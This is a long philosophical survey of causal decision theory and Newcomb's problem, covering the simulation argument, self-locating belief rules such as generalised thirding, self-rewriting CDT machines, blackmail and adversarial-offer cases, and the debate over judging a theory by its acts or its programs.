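Spohn's argument requires a decision that the agent made before the forecast. A causal decision theorist who has not been reprogrammed and decides only at the boxes may have another reason to take one box. Suppose the predictor makes his forecast by running a detailed simulation of her. The simulation stands before simulated boxes and thinks the same thoughts as she does, so she cannot tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, her choice comes before the predictor acts and causes him to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

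In *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered this as a way to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. Neal (2006) gives the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* and mentions that a philosophy journal rejected his paper on it twenty years earlier. He thinks the only plausible way to predict a difficult choice so accurately is to measure the person's brain and simulate her thinking. On a functionalist view, anything that processes information in the right way has a mind, so the simulation is a second conscious being.

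The causal graph has two choices in it:

```
simulated choice ---> forecast ---> opaque box ---> real agent's payoff

^
real choice -------------------------------------------+
```

If the agent might be the predictor's simulation, every causal arrow runs forward in time. Each choice affects either the forecast or the taking of the boxes, whereas in Spohn's model one decision affects both. The agent does not know which of the two choices she is making.

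### The threshold

Let *p* be her probability that she is the simulation, and suppose that she wants the real agent to get as much money as possible. She cannot influence which of the two she is, so this can serve as *K* in the causal formula. Taking one box instead of two gains the real agent $1,000,000 if she is the simulation, and loses $1,000 if she is the real agent. The expected advantage of one-boxing is

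1,000,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)

which is positive if *p* exceeds 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. If she considers the two possibilities equally likely, the advantage is $499,500, the figure that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer give in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

She doesn't have to believe that the other agent will choose as she does. If she is the simulation, taking one box leads the predictor to put in $1,000,000, which the real agent gets whether he takes one box or two. If she is the real agent, taking one box loses her $1,000 whatever the simulation did. So she can hold the other's choice fixed, as CDT requires, and the calculation still favours one box.

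Neal also considers a predictor whose careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after an accurate simulation. If the predictor is still right with probability *r*, the simulated choice changes the probability of a full box by 2*r* − 1 instead of 1. If *p* is one half, one-boxing is then better when *r* exceeds 0.5005, which is also EDT's threshold. But if the simulation itself leaves out an argument that occurs to real people, anyone who thinks of that argument has evidence that she is real.

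### Whose money the simulation wants

The calculation assumed that a simulated agent cares how much money the real agent gets. Neal says that the simulated "you" needs sympathy for the real one, unless "you" were going to give the money to charity anyway. Aaronson stipulates that the goal is to maximise the real person's earnings.

If she cares only about herself, however, the expected value favors taking both boxes. Doing so gains her $1,000 if she is the real agent and costs her nothing if she is the simulation, because the million would go to someone else. The expected advantage of two-boxing is therefore $1,000(1 − *p*), where *p* is her probability of being the simulation. This is positive unless she is certain that she is the simulation. If she also values simulated money, she has another reason to take both simulated boxes.

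She needs very little concern for the real agent, though. Suppose that, if she is the simulation, she values each dollar the real agent receives as much as *w* dollars of her own. One-boxing is better if 1,000,000*pw* exceeds 1,000(1 − *p*), so with *p* at one half, *w* only has to exceed 0.001. Altruistic goals alone did not make Schwarz's CDT machine take one box, but they can if the machine may be a simulation, because taking one box may then help the real machine. A machine with an impersonal goal, such as funding a hospital, needs no altruism towards its copy, because both have the goal of funding the same hospital.

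### What the simulation sees

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, points out that a simulation would not serve its purpose if the simulated agent could tell it was being simulated. This matters when the agent sees something before choosing, because a simulated agent may see it too.

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the result depends on what the predictor simulates. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb’s problem* examines this for both CDT and EDT. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent looking at a full box, and fills the real one only if the simulation leaves the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees the million may then be the simulation, so CDT recommends taking one box if *p* is above the threshold. An agent who sees an empty box must be real, and should take the $1,000. A designer would program these choices in advance. But if the predictor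 simulates the agent looking at an empty box, an agent who sees the million must be real and should take both boxes.

Counterfactual Blackmail works similarly if the researcher makes his forecast by simulating the machine and showing the simulation proof that the virus has been released. Suppose the machine expects to pay. If it is the simulation, refusing saves the real machine $100 million, because the researcher then doesn't release the virus. If it is the real machine, refusing costs an extra $50 million. Refusing is therefore better if *p*, the probability that it is the simulation, exceeds one third. Since both machines would see the proof, a machine that expects to pay should think it is equally likely to be either, so it should refuse. A machine that expects to refuse should also refuse, because it can conclude that it is the simulation, as the researcher would never attack the real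 one.

### Two rules for self-locating belief

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. In the cases so far, the predictor always ran one simulation, so one half was a natural value for *p*. Philosophers disagree about what *p* should be if he only sometimes runs one.

Philosophers usually discuss this using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday, and then toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget Monday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin lands heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she already knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing since. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the awakenings happen in runs where the coin lands heads.

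As general rules, *halfing* leaves the probability of each possible course of events unchanged and divides it evenly among the agent's instances in it, while *thirding* weights each instance by how often one should expect it to occur. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability *s* and otherwise fills the box at random:

| Rule | Probability of being the simulation | One-boxing is better if |
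|---|---|---|
| Halfing | *s*/2 | *s* exceeds about 0.2% |
| Thirding | *s*/(1 + *s*) | *s* exceeds 0.1% |

Someone choosing a program before the forecast would also use a threshold of 0.1%, by the designer's calculation for an otherwise perfect predictor. If *s* is 0.15%, a one-boxing program is worth $500 more in advance than a two-boxing one, and a thirder at the boxes agrees that one-boxing is better. A halfer takes both boxes, because at a probability of 0.075% the million is worth only $750 to her. So simulations make CDT agree with the best advance plan here only if the agent is also a thirder.

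### From copies to anything that resembles the agent

*Generalised thirding* extends the rule to any problem with several decision points. The agent's probability of being at a given point is the expected number of times that point occurs, divided by the total expected number of occurrences of all the points. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that CDT combined with this rule always permits the policy that is best in advance, if the only other instances of the agent are exact copies. CDT permits a policy if no act looks better to an agent who expects to follow it.

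Cooper and colleagues asked whether the result still holds when the predictor, or a similar person, is not an exact copy. They call anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a *dependant*, and describe the dependence with a function that maps the agent's probabilities for each act to the dependant's. The dependence need not be causal. The "best" policy is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent having it, which is EDT's standard.

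One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only Theodora does. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories, chooses twice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *x*, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2*x*² − (4/3)*x*³.

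Theodora could produce this formula, which looks arbitrary, by simulating Dorothea three times, then following the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. In that model, Theodora's two choices involve six simulations, so generalised thirding gives Dorothea a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which CDT permits.

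CDT also permits two worse policies:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected utility in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

The middle policy is the worst one available. Always defecting passes the test because a single simulation that cooperated would lose the vote to the other two.

The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. If an agent expects all her instances to take both boxes, no single instance can change the prediction, so CDT permits her to take both and get $1,000. By the same calculation as for the twins, CDT also permits her to take both boxes about one time in 6,000 and one box otherwise, which yields slightly over $1,000,000 on average. This problem does not arise with a single simulation, because its choice always determines the prediction.

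Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) also found that a policy must pass CDT's test to be the best overall, but that passing is not enough. (SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for generalised thirding.) Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues treat CDT with generalised thirding as an equilibrium concept, an alternative to choosing what is best in advance. An agent who wants the best policy still needs a way to pick it out from those that pass.

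### Generalised Generalised Thirding

Not every dependence can come from a fixed number of simulated choices, because such a process always gives a polynomial in the agent's probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. In a second version of the twins' story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random one time in five. If *x* is the probability that Dorothea tries to cooperate, Theodora cooperates with probability √(0.8*x* + 0.1), which is not a polynomial. The best policy here is always to try to cooperate.

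Cooper and colleagues offer three ways to use simulations and one that does without them:

| Approach | What the agent supposes | Condition on the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | Each dependant samples a fixed number of simulated choices | A polynomial without negative coefficients |
| Approximation | The samples grow, so the model comes ever closer to the real dependence | Continuous |
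| Local simulation | The simulations reproduce the effect of small changes to the policy she expects to follow | Differentiable |
| Generalised Generalised Thirding | No simulations, only a weight for each dependant | Differentiable |

Under the approximation approach, some sequence of policies that CDT permits in the successive models provably approaches the set of best policies. Under the other three approaches, CDT permits the best policy directly.

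*Generalised Generalised Thirding* multiplies the expected number of times each decision point occurs by a weight ρ. If *N*<sub>s</sub> is that number for point *s*, the agent's probability of being there is

*P*(*s*) = ρ<sub>s</sub> × *N*<sub>s</sub> / Σ<sub>t</sub> ρ<sub>t</sub> × *N*<sub>t</sub>

where *t* runs over all the decision points. The rule also specifies how an act of hers would change the dependant's probabilities if she were that dependant. The weight and this change together have to reproduce how the dependant responds to small changes in her policy.

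For the second version of the twins, the paper uses a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for each of Theodora's two choices. Dorothea's probability of being herself is then 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. Cooperating loses 2 if she is herself and gains 0.6 on average if she is Theodora, so its expected advantage is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, and CDT recommends it.

The main theorem covers every problem with a differentiable dependence. CDT with this rule permits a policy exactly when a small shift towards any act would not, to a first approximation, increase the policy's expected utility as calculated in advance. The best policy always meets this condition. A policy that is only better than its neighbours, or one where the slope is zero, as with Dorothea's 0.36, may also meet it.

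The paper also shows that the method must fail for some problems with a discontinuous dependence. In these problems, CDT cannot permit the best policy under any self-locating beliefs that meet two modest requirements. First, if an exact copy of the agent may exist, she must give some probability to being that copy and believe that her choice affects what it does. Second, she must give no probability to being in a situation that cannot occur.

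The instances must randomise independently as well. Suppose an agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, and a predictor who simulated her has put $3 in the box that the simulation did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. Picking a box at random is worth 50 cents on average if the simulation's random choice is separate from hers. If they always pick the same box, she should decline. But if she expects to decline, she will think the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, so CDT recommends taking one. Software instances could easily make the same random choice, since someone who copies a program may also copy the seed of its random number generator.

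### Predictors who do not simulate

The predictor may not need to run a simulation. Aaronson argues that he does, because a person could base her choice on anything about herself. He imagines someone who counts the letters in the names of a childhood camp, a counsellor and a forbidden snack, and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. To predict this, the predictor would have to reproduce her memories and train of thought. Commenters on Aaronson's post replied that people don't usually choose this way, so the predictor might only have to model a small part of the brain. If Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could just check whether she knew and accepted it.

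Neal says that anyone who rejects simulation should explain how else the predictor could be so accurate. But Newcomb's problem only requires a predictor who is right slightly more than half the time, and he could manage that with a questionnaire. A questionnaire doesn't involve simulating the agent, so an agent who knows that he used one should set *p* to zero and take both boxes. If she doesn't know his method, a 0.1% chance that he used a simulation is enough for a thirder to take one box.

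Generalised Generalised Thirding would also apply to the questionnaire if its result depends smoothly on the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent should think she might be some entity may depend only on how that entity behaves, which would justify identifying with a prediction that isn't a simulation. They deliberately let her assign some probability to being a dependant who sees something different from what she sees, because otherwise twins with different-coloured shoes could tell themselves apart, and CDT would again recommend defecting.

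A two-boxer will object that Dorothea can look at her shoes to check whether she is Theodora. Her probability of being Theodora also doesn't behave like an ordinary belief, because the weights are partly arbitrary and no evidence could show which of the resulting probabilities is correct. If Theodora's weight is 4 instead of 2, Dorothea's probability of being herself falls from 1/6 to 1/11. The effect her act has if she is Theodora is then halved to compensate, so CDT permits the same policies.

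The beliefs therefore need support from something other than the wish to take one box. The paper's definition helps a little, because it does not allow the beliefs to depend on the agent's utilities. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* discusses the natural approach of testing self-locating beliefs by whether the actions they prescribe are reasonable. That test cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which action is reasonable. The case for taking one box is much stronger when the agent has evidence that the predictor runs simulations. She can then set *p* from what she knows about his method, and a causal decision theorist has no special reason to reject the result.

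### The simulated designer

Son-of-CDT's cutoff assumes that an installation cannot influence a prediction based on older information. This assumption may be wrong if the predictor simulates the designer. That is an inference from the simulation argument, not a result from the literature. Cooper and colleagues come close to the issue in discussing the predictor who relies on genes, but there they set aside "questions of anthropic uncertainty".

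Take the CDT machine that rewrites itself at 7am, and a predictor who scanned it at 6am. He has to work out which program it will install. Suppose he does this by running the scanned code on his own computer, past the rewriting and up to the boxes:

```
simulated installation ---> simulated choice ---> forecast ---> opaque box ---> payoff

^
real installation -----------> real choice ----------------------------------------+
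```

The real machine and the simulated one are now both deciding whether to add the exception for predictors with old information, and both of their clocks show 7am. In the real machine, the exception gains $1,000. In the simulated one, it makes the predictor leave the box empty, which costs the real machine $1,000,000. If *p* is one half, leaving the exception out is better by $499,500 in expectation. The earlier argument for adding it assumed that the machine knew it was the real one.

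The cutoff no longer applies to this predictor, even though his information dates from an hour before the real installation. For the same reason, the machine in Retro Blackmail should accept its patch if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that it is the researcher's simulation. Both conclusions hold only if the simulated machine cares about the real one's losses.

The exception is still worth $1,000 against other predictors with old information. One such predictor might prove a theorem about the old code without running it. Another might simulate the old program facing the boxes but leave out the installation. A machine deciding what to install knows that it isn't that simulation. So the best program would take both boxes only when the predictor used old information and did not simulate the installation. If the machine can't tell which predictors simulated the installation, and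 a fraction *s* of those with old information did, a thirder would omit the exception once *s* exceeds 0.1%.

A human designer has less reason than a machine to think she is a simulation, because running a copy of a program is far easier than simulating a person. But if she adopted Generalised Generalised Thirding, nobody would have to simulate her. Ada, who expects Boris to write the same program as she does, would then think she was equally likely to be either designer. She gains 2 by cooperating if she is Boris and loses 1 if she is Ada, so she would write a cooperating program. The cutoff would no longer matter, even for designers who have never met, but only if Ada can reasonably doubt that she is Ada.

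## Does the designed agent vindicate or embarrass causal decision theory?

Causal decision theorists and their critics mostly agree about which program CDT would install, but they disagree about whether that program counts for or against the theory. Defenders point out that CDT by itself recommends installing a one-boxing program whenever a predictor will later read it. Critics find it odd that a machine following a theory of rational choice would begin by replacing that theory because the theory itself recommends doing so.

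### The best program and the best act

The defence can be put as a short argument:

1. If a predictor is going to read a machine's program, the machine earns more with a program that takes one box.
2. CDT recommends installing that program, using its ordinary formula.
3. CDT therefore recognises the money that one-boxers make, and credits it to the installation instead of the later act of leaving $1,000 behind.

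Critics accept the calculation but ask how the later act can be a mistake if a rational designer would choose it for her machine. Defenders answer that which program is best and which act is best are different questions. Suppose a company owns a building worth $500,000 to it and hires a negotiator known for walking out on any offer below $1 million. Most buyers therefore offer $1 million. One buyer has only $900,000 and offers that. If the negotiator walks out, the company misses a $400,000 gain. Hiring him may still have been its most profitable choice, because his reputation raised the other offers.

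The same holds for beliefs. If a billionaire pays for every machine that believes 91 is prime, a designer has a good reason to install the belief, but it is still false, because 91 is 7 × 13. Critics can reply that the billionaire pays for the error itself, while Newcomb's predictor cares only about how many boxes the machine takes. For a causal decision theorist this difference doesn't matter, because in both cases the payment depends on what the designer installed and is made before the machine acts.

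Defenders of causal decision theory expect its advice to change at the cutoff and see no inconsistency in that. They compare it to insuring a house before a fire but refusing to pay for the same policy after the house has burned down. The policy is worth buying only while it can still affect what the owner receives.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have a taunt for two-boxers, which can also be written as an argument:

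1. People who take one box earn more on average than people who take both.
2. Everybody can see this before choosing.
3. If one way of choosing foreseeably earns more than another, it is the rational way to choose.

Two-boxers deny that higher average earnings make a choice rational. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, concluded from Newcomb's problem that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis agreed, but preferred to call these people "pre-rewarded" to make clear that the irrational choice doesn't bring the money, since the predictor pays before anyone chooses.

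Suppose two people each face a new pair of boxes a hundred times, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The one-boxer collects about $99 million and the two-boxer about $1.1 million. But the predictor put about $99 million in the one-boxer's opaque boxes and only about $1 million in the two-boxer's. Given what was already in the boxes, the one-boxer would have collected $100,000 more by taking both every time, while the two-boxer could not have collected any more.

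Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, uses a similar distinction to answer the taunt. In his dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is long-run wealth *creation*, not long-run wealth. She adopts a new causal theory of choice to reach this conclusion, so the dialogue does not simply defend the standard one. The designer can still use the distinction, because installing a one-boxing program before the forecast causes the predictor to put the million in the box, and she can claim to have created that wealth.

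Lewis wanted more than a reply that satisfied two-boxers. He hoped to show one-boxers that a predictor could do the same to them, by rewarding whatever choice EDT counts as irrational. As he admitted, this predictor turns out to be impossible. Let *P*<sub>1</sub> be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and *P*<sub>2</sub> her probability that it is there if she takes both. EDT's verdict depends on whether *P*<sub>1</sub> exceeds *P*<sub>2</sub> by more than 0.001, and every possible verdict leads to a contradiction:

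| EDT's verdict | What it requires | Choice the predictor rewards | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | *P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>2</sub> below 0.001 | One box | *P*<sub>1</sub> near 1, *P*<sub>2</sub> near 0 |
| A tie | *P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>2</sub> equal to 0.001 | Neither | Both near 0 |
| One box | *P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>2</sub> above 0.001 | Both boxes | *P*<sub>1</sub> near 0, *P*<sub>2</sub> near 1 |

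Some people suggested to Lewis that a follower of EDT could be certain that she would choose rationally, infer that there was no million for her, and take both boxes to get the thousand. Lewis replied that someone who is certain what she will do has stopped deliberating.

A follower of EDT therefore never expects, when choosing, that the million goes to those who choose the other option. A two-boxer does expect this, and the taunt relies on that difference. But EDT has this advantage only at the moment of choice. With transparent boxes, EDT's followers usually find the large box empty, and anyone who committed in advance to taking one box on seeing the million could taunt them too.

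In *When to take one box, when to take two* (August 2026), Neal defends CDT against the taunt by asking how a predictor could really work. Without fantastic technology, the predictor would have to rely on statistical patterns, perhaps in people's ages, school grades and places of birth, and would be only moderately accurate. If the predictor is right 60% of the time, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000, and two in five two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. Taking only one box doesn't change one's school grades, and Neal hopes everyone will agree that it is rational to take both here. He thinks that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, in which case CDT recommends taking one box. He concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every concrete version of the problem.

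This works less well for machines, which Neal leaves out of his standard problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. If the predictor does so by running a copy, the copy has a causal reason to take one box, but only if it cares about the original's money. A selfish CDT machine facing a nearly perfect predictor can therefore take both boxes and reliably end up with a thousand dollars.

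### One choice or a whole life

Whether the one-boxing machine is really more successful depends on the comparison. Schwarz distinguishes comparing agents who face the same choice from comparing everything that happens to them because of how they choose. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a 99% accurate predictor shows how far apart the results can be:

| What one compares | Machine that always takes both boxes | Machine that leaves the $1,000 if it sees the million |
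|---|---|---|
| Winnings when the million is there | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Winnings when it is missing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over both possibilities | $11,000 | $990,010 |

The machine that always takes both boxes does at least as well as the other machine in each situation, but the other machine is in the better situation far more often. Schwarz accepts that average payoff is a sensible measure for an engineer who wants her machine to earn the most over its lifetime, but he doesn't accept it as a test of which choice is rational. He thinks a better test is how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admits that he cannot prove this to someone who prefers the average.

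Even the answer to the engineer's question depends on the agent's environment. If someone punishes machines that follow functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's version of LDT, and offers generous options to CDT machines, the engineer should build a CDT machine. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by claiming success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do in that problem. Schwarz replies that by causal standards Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the agent's winnings also depend on the content of the opaque box, which the agent cannot control.

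Schwarz adds a case that he thinks functional decision theory handles badly even over a lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He follows functional decision theory, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed it too. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. The theory therefore recommends that he have children, and he has a much worse life than a follower of causal decision theory. A commenter objected that the theory at least makes such people more likely to exist, but Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better.

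Son-of-CDT would avoid this misery because the father chose before it was installed, and so before the cutoff. The exception for old information, which makes it do so badly in Retro Blackmail, here keeps it from making a sacrifice for something that has already happened.

If defenders of CDT dismiss one-boxers' earnings at the boxes, they can't praise Son-of-CDT just because it earns more than CDT. They can be consistent by counting only what a choice brings about. The designer's choice brings about the million, while the choice at the boxes brings about at most an extra thousand.

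### Opposite advice from the same preferences

Critics think that the need for a successor already shows that something is wrong with CDT:

1. CDT can advise a machine to become a cooperator in the morning and a defector in the afternoon, although its goals have not changed.
2. The machine can foresee this in the morning, and would pay to stop its later self from following CDT.
3. A sound theory of choice would not have its followers pay to escape its advice.

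Causal decision theorists reject the claim about sound theories. In the copying example, the machine could influence its opponent in the morning but not in the afternoon. If a theory's advice depends on what an agent can influence, that advice should change when the influence disappears. Oesterheld and Conitzer, who reject orthodox CDT, accept this defence for Newcomb's problem. There too, the advice changes at an identifiable moment, when the agent loses causal control over the opaque box.

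They also think that followers of EDT would be hypocritical to press the charge, because EDT's advice changes when an agent sees into a transparent box. Soares and Fallenstein describe an example with more money at stake, *Evidential Blackmail*. A machine thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a company it has invested in is about to suffer a scandal, which would cost the machine $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the machine finds out whether the scandal is coming. He then asks the machine for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the machine will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. His message explains this rule.

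Once the message arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal. EDT therefore recommends paying and losing $100 million over refusing and losing $150 million, though the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal. A machine that pays receives the message 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average. A machine that refuses loses only $0.6 million on average, from the occasional scandal. A designer who follows EDT and chooses before the researcher makes his prediction would therefore install a program that refuses. CDT refuses even after the message arrives, so only EDT needs a successor in this case.

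Critics also complain that a CDT machine would pay to avoid certain patches, as in Retro Blackmail. Defenders can say that calling the patch an improvement assumes what is in dispute, since by the machine's own calculation the patch only increases its losses. They can also repeat their reply to the taunt, that the CDT agent was given worse options than everyone else.

### Buying a box that is probably empty

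Oesterheld and Conitzer note that any decision theory earns less than some rival in a problem that rewards the rival's followers, so low earnings alone prove little. They therefore looked for a case in which a CDT agent turns down a good option. An agent who could have walked away without losing anything is harder to excuse, and other people have a reason to seek out such an agent.

In the *Adversarial Offer*, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer cannot make his choice unpredictable to her by randomizing. Whichever box he buys contains the $3 with probability 0.25, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average, while declining costs him nothing.

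CDT still recommends buying a box. Let *p*<sub>0</sub>, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box is full with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>, and the second with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>. These two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*<sub>0</sub>, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. As soon as the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty and wishes he had bought the other one.

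The seller can profit even if her predictions are less accurate than this. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then values one of them at at least 5 cents more than its price, and loses about 5.5 cents on average by buying it.

A second scenario turns the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He can't commit in advance to refusing the boxes. Because he follows CDT, on Monday he treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event, and he predicts that he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept it by refusing to pay on Monday and buying nothing on Tuesday.

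Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this change of advice worse than the one in Newcomb's problem. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer has no more influence over it on Monday than on Tuesday. CDT's advice changes only because CDT evaluates the buyer's present choice differently from his later ones.

Whether installing a program would prevent these losses depends on the date. Suppose the buyer is a CDT machine that may be able to fix its conduct in advance. The following results are inferences from Oesterheld and Conitzer's figures:

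| Opportunity to install a program | What CDT recommends | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, if the seller will read the new program | A program that declines both offers | $0 |
| Monday, after the prediction | A program that buys a box on Tuesday | −$0.25 |
| None | Paying to cancel the offer | −$0.20 |

On Saturday the machine can influence what the seller will predict, so it expects a program that buys a box to lose 25 cents on average. On Monday it no longer can, so it compares its programs with the contents of the boxes held fixed, and buying the better box seems to be worth at least 50 cents. Being able to install a program on Monday therefore saves it from paying the 20 cents but leaves it 5 cents worse off on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise conclude that a version of CDT that chooses whole policies escapes the certain loss but still buys a box.

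Son-of-CDT therefore voluntarily loses money to any seller who predicts its choices from old code. Remembering earlier losses doesn't protect it, because the calculation that makes one box look worth buying holds whatever it believes about the seller.

A defender of CDT might let the agent toss a coin to pick a box, which earns 50 cents on average if the seller can't foresee the toss. But standard CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing the box it considers better, and a seller who sees the toss can empty both boxes. A more substantial change would let the agent hold several probability distributions and judge each option by the worst of them. In one distribution the first box is probably empty, and in another the second is, so the agent declines both. It still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because doing so is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one under every distribution.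 Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this change among those worth exploring, and call their first scenario a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT.

### Acting as one would have committed to act

Many critics think agents should not need an installation. Their favourite example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert without cash. A selfish driver who predicts people very well will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $10,000 there. Once they arrive, he cannot make her pay, so both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. The driver usually foresees this and leaves their followers in the desert.

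The hitchhiker would gladly strap on a device that would hurt her badly unless she paid. Critics object that she shouldn't need the device, since she could simply pay. On their view, keeping a useful commitment is a skill that rational people should have even if they never had a chance to bind themselves. A machine with this skill would keep any commitment it would have wanted to install, whether or not anybody installed it.

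One objection to this view is that the agent sometimes knowingly gives up money. In the city, the hitchhiker knows what each option will bring, and she picks the one that leaves her $10,000 poorer. Many philosophers think that an agent who knows all the payoffs should take the highest. Critics reply that the case for two-boxing relies on the same principle, since anyone who could see into the opaque box would know that taking both boxes pays more. Someone who already rejects that argument has less reason to insist on the principle in the city.

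It is also unclear which earlier moment should count. The hitchhiker might ask what she would have committed to when she saw the car, or in childhood, or before she knew anything about the world, and the answers can differ. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which a trivial choice changes the answer. On Thursday an agent chooses whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans him, and on Saturday he faces Newcomb's boxes. If he should follow the policy he would have chosen before his first decision, he should take one box. If the peppermint choice is removed from the story, his first decision comes after the scan, and by the same rule he should take both.

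They also imagine that the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the 20 cents. The couple share their money, their beliefs and their decision theory, but a rule about following one's own earlier policy doesn't apply to her husband's.

Unlike the critics' rule, son-of-CDT specifies the relevant date. It uses the moment when somebody actually installed the program, because from then on the program could affect other people's predictions. A peppermint on Thursday is irrelevant unless the agent can also commit on Thursday to what he will do on Saturday. But this answer doesn't help agents who never had a chance to commit in advance, and those are the agents for whom critics want a rule.

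Some people who side with the critics suspect that the two sides no longer disagree about much of substance. Both think it is better to be the kind of person who pays, and that anyone who can commit to paying should do so. They may differ only about whether to call the payment in the city rational. This is plausible when a designer can settle the matter beforehand, but less plausible when a machine is offered a patch after a blackmailer has copied its code, because the two views then recommend different actions.

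### A successor that is hard to foresee

Critics in discussions of updateless decision theory have a more practical complaint about successors in general. They call a successor opaque because we can't predict what the machine will do just by applying its current decision theory to its situation. We first have to work out what program will replace that theory, and then what the new program will do. They also call the successor unmotivated, because anyone with an independent reason to favour such a program would describe it directly, without mentioning the theory that selects it.

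Causal decision theorists have part of an answer. The cutoff describes the successor directly, and it is there because an installation can influence some predictions and not others. But this description leaves much about the successor unspecified. Suppose a designer's machine won't be able to tell whether a perfect predictor read its code or relied on old information. Under CDT, she should install two-boxing if she thinks there is a 0.05% chance that the predictor read the code, and one-boxing if she thinks the chance is 0.2%. An observer who knows that she follows CDT, but not what she believes, can't predict which she will install.

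Another reply to the complaint is that someone who trusts a theory's decisions has no obvious reason to distrust its choice of a successor, since that is one more decision. People don't usually demand a separate account of every other change a machine might make to itself. If they don't trust the theory's decisions, they have a problem whether or not the machine replaces itself.

This is a good reply for a convinced causal decision theorist, because she has no grounds for accepting CDT's advice about boxes and rejecting its advice about programs. It has less force for somebody who thinks CDT is right about almost everything except predictors. Such a person can let a CDT machine buy shares or plan a route and still object to it choosing a successor. A bad purchase is a single error, whereas a mistaken exception for old predictions stays in the code and passes to every later machine.

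Soares and Fallenstein concede that CDT's faults would not matter if the program it selected were satisfactory, since machines that started with CDT would then repair themselves. Their case against relying on this self-repair therefore rests on Retro Blackmail and similar problems, in which the program CDT selects still does badly.

### Acts, programs, or agreement between them

Much of this disagreement comes from using different standards for a decision theory. One can judge it by the acts it recommends, by the programs it recommends, or by whether the two agree.

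Lewis and Schwarz judge a decision theory by the acts it recommends. If an act is the best that the agent can do in her situation, the theory is right to recommend it, even if she would earlier have installed a program that acts differently. By this standard, Son-of-CDT can't count against CDT, but it can't support it much either, since installing it is just one more act that CDT correctly recommends. The Adversarial Offer remains a problem for CDT because it involves a single act, which the agent regrets at once.

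People who build machines seem to find it more natural to judge a theory by its programs, but they still have to say what makes one program better than another. If the best program is the one whose installation has the best effects, CDT selects it by definition. If it is the one whose owners end up richest, LDT without the exception does better against predictors with old code. Choosing between these measures largely repeats the disagreement over Newcomb's problem, because the first assumes the causal view and the second assumes that earnings should count in a program's favor even when installing it did not cause them.

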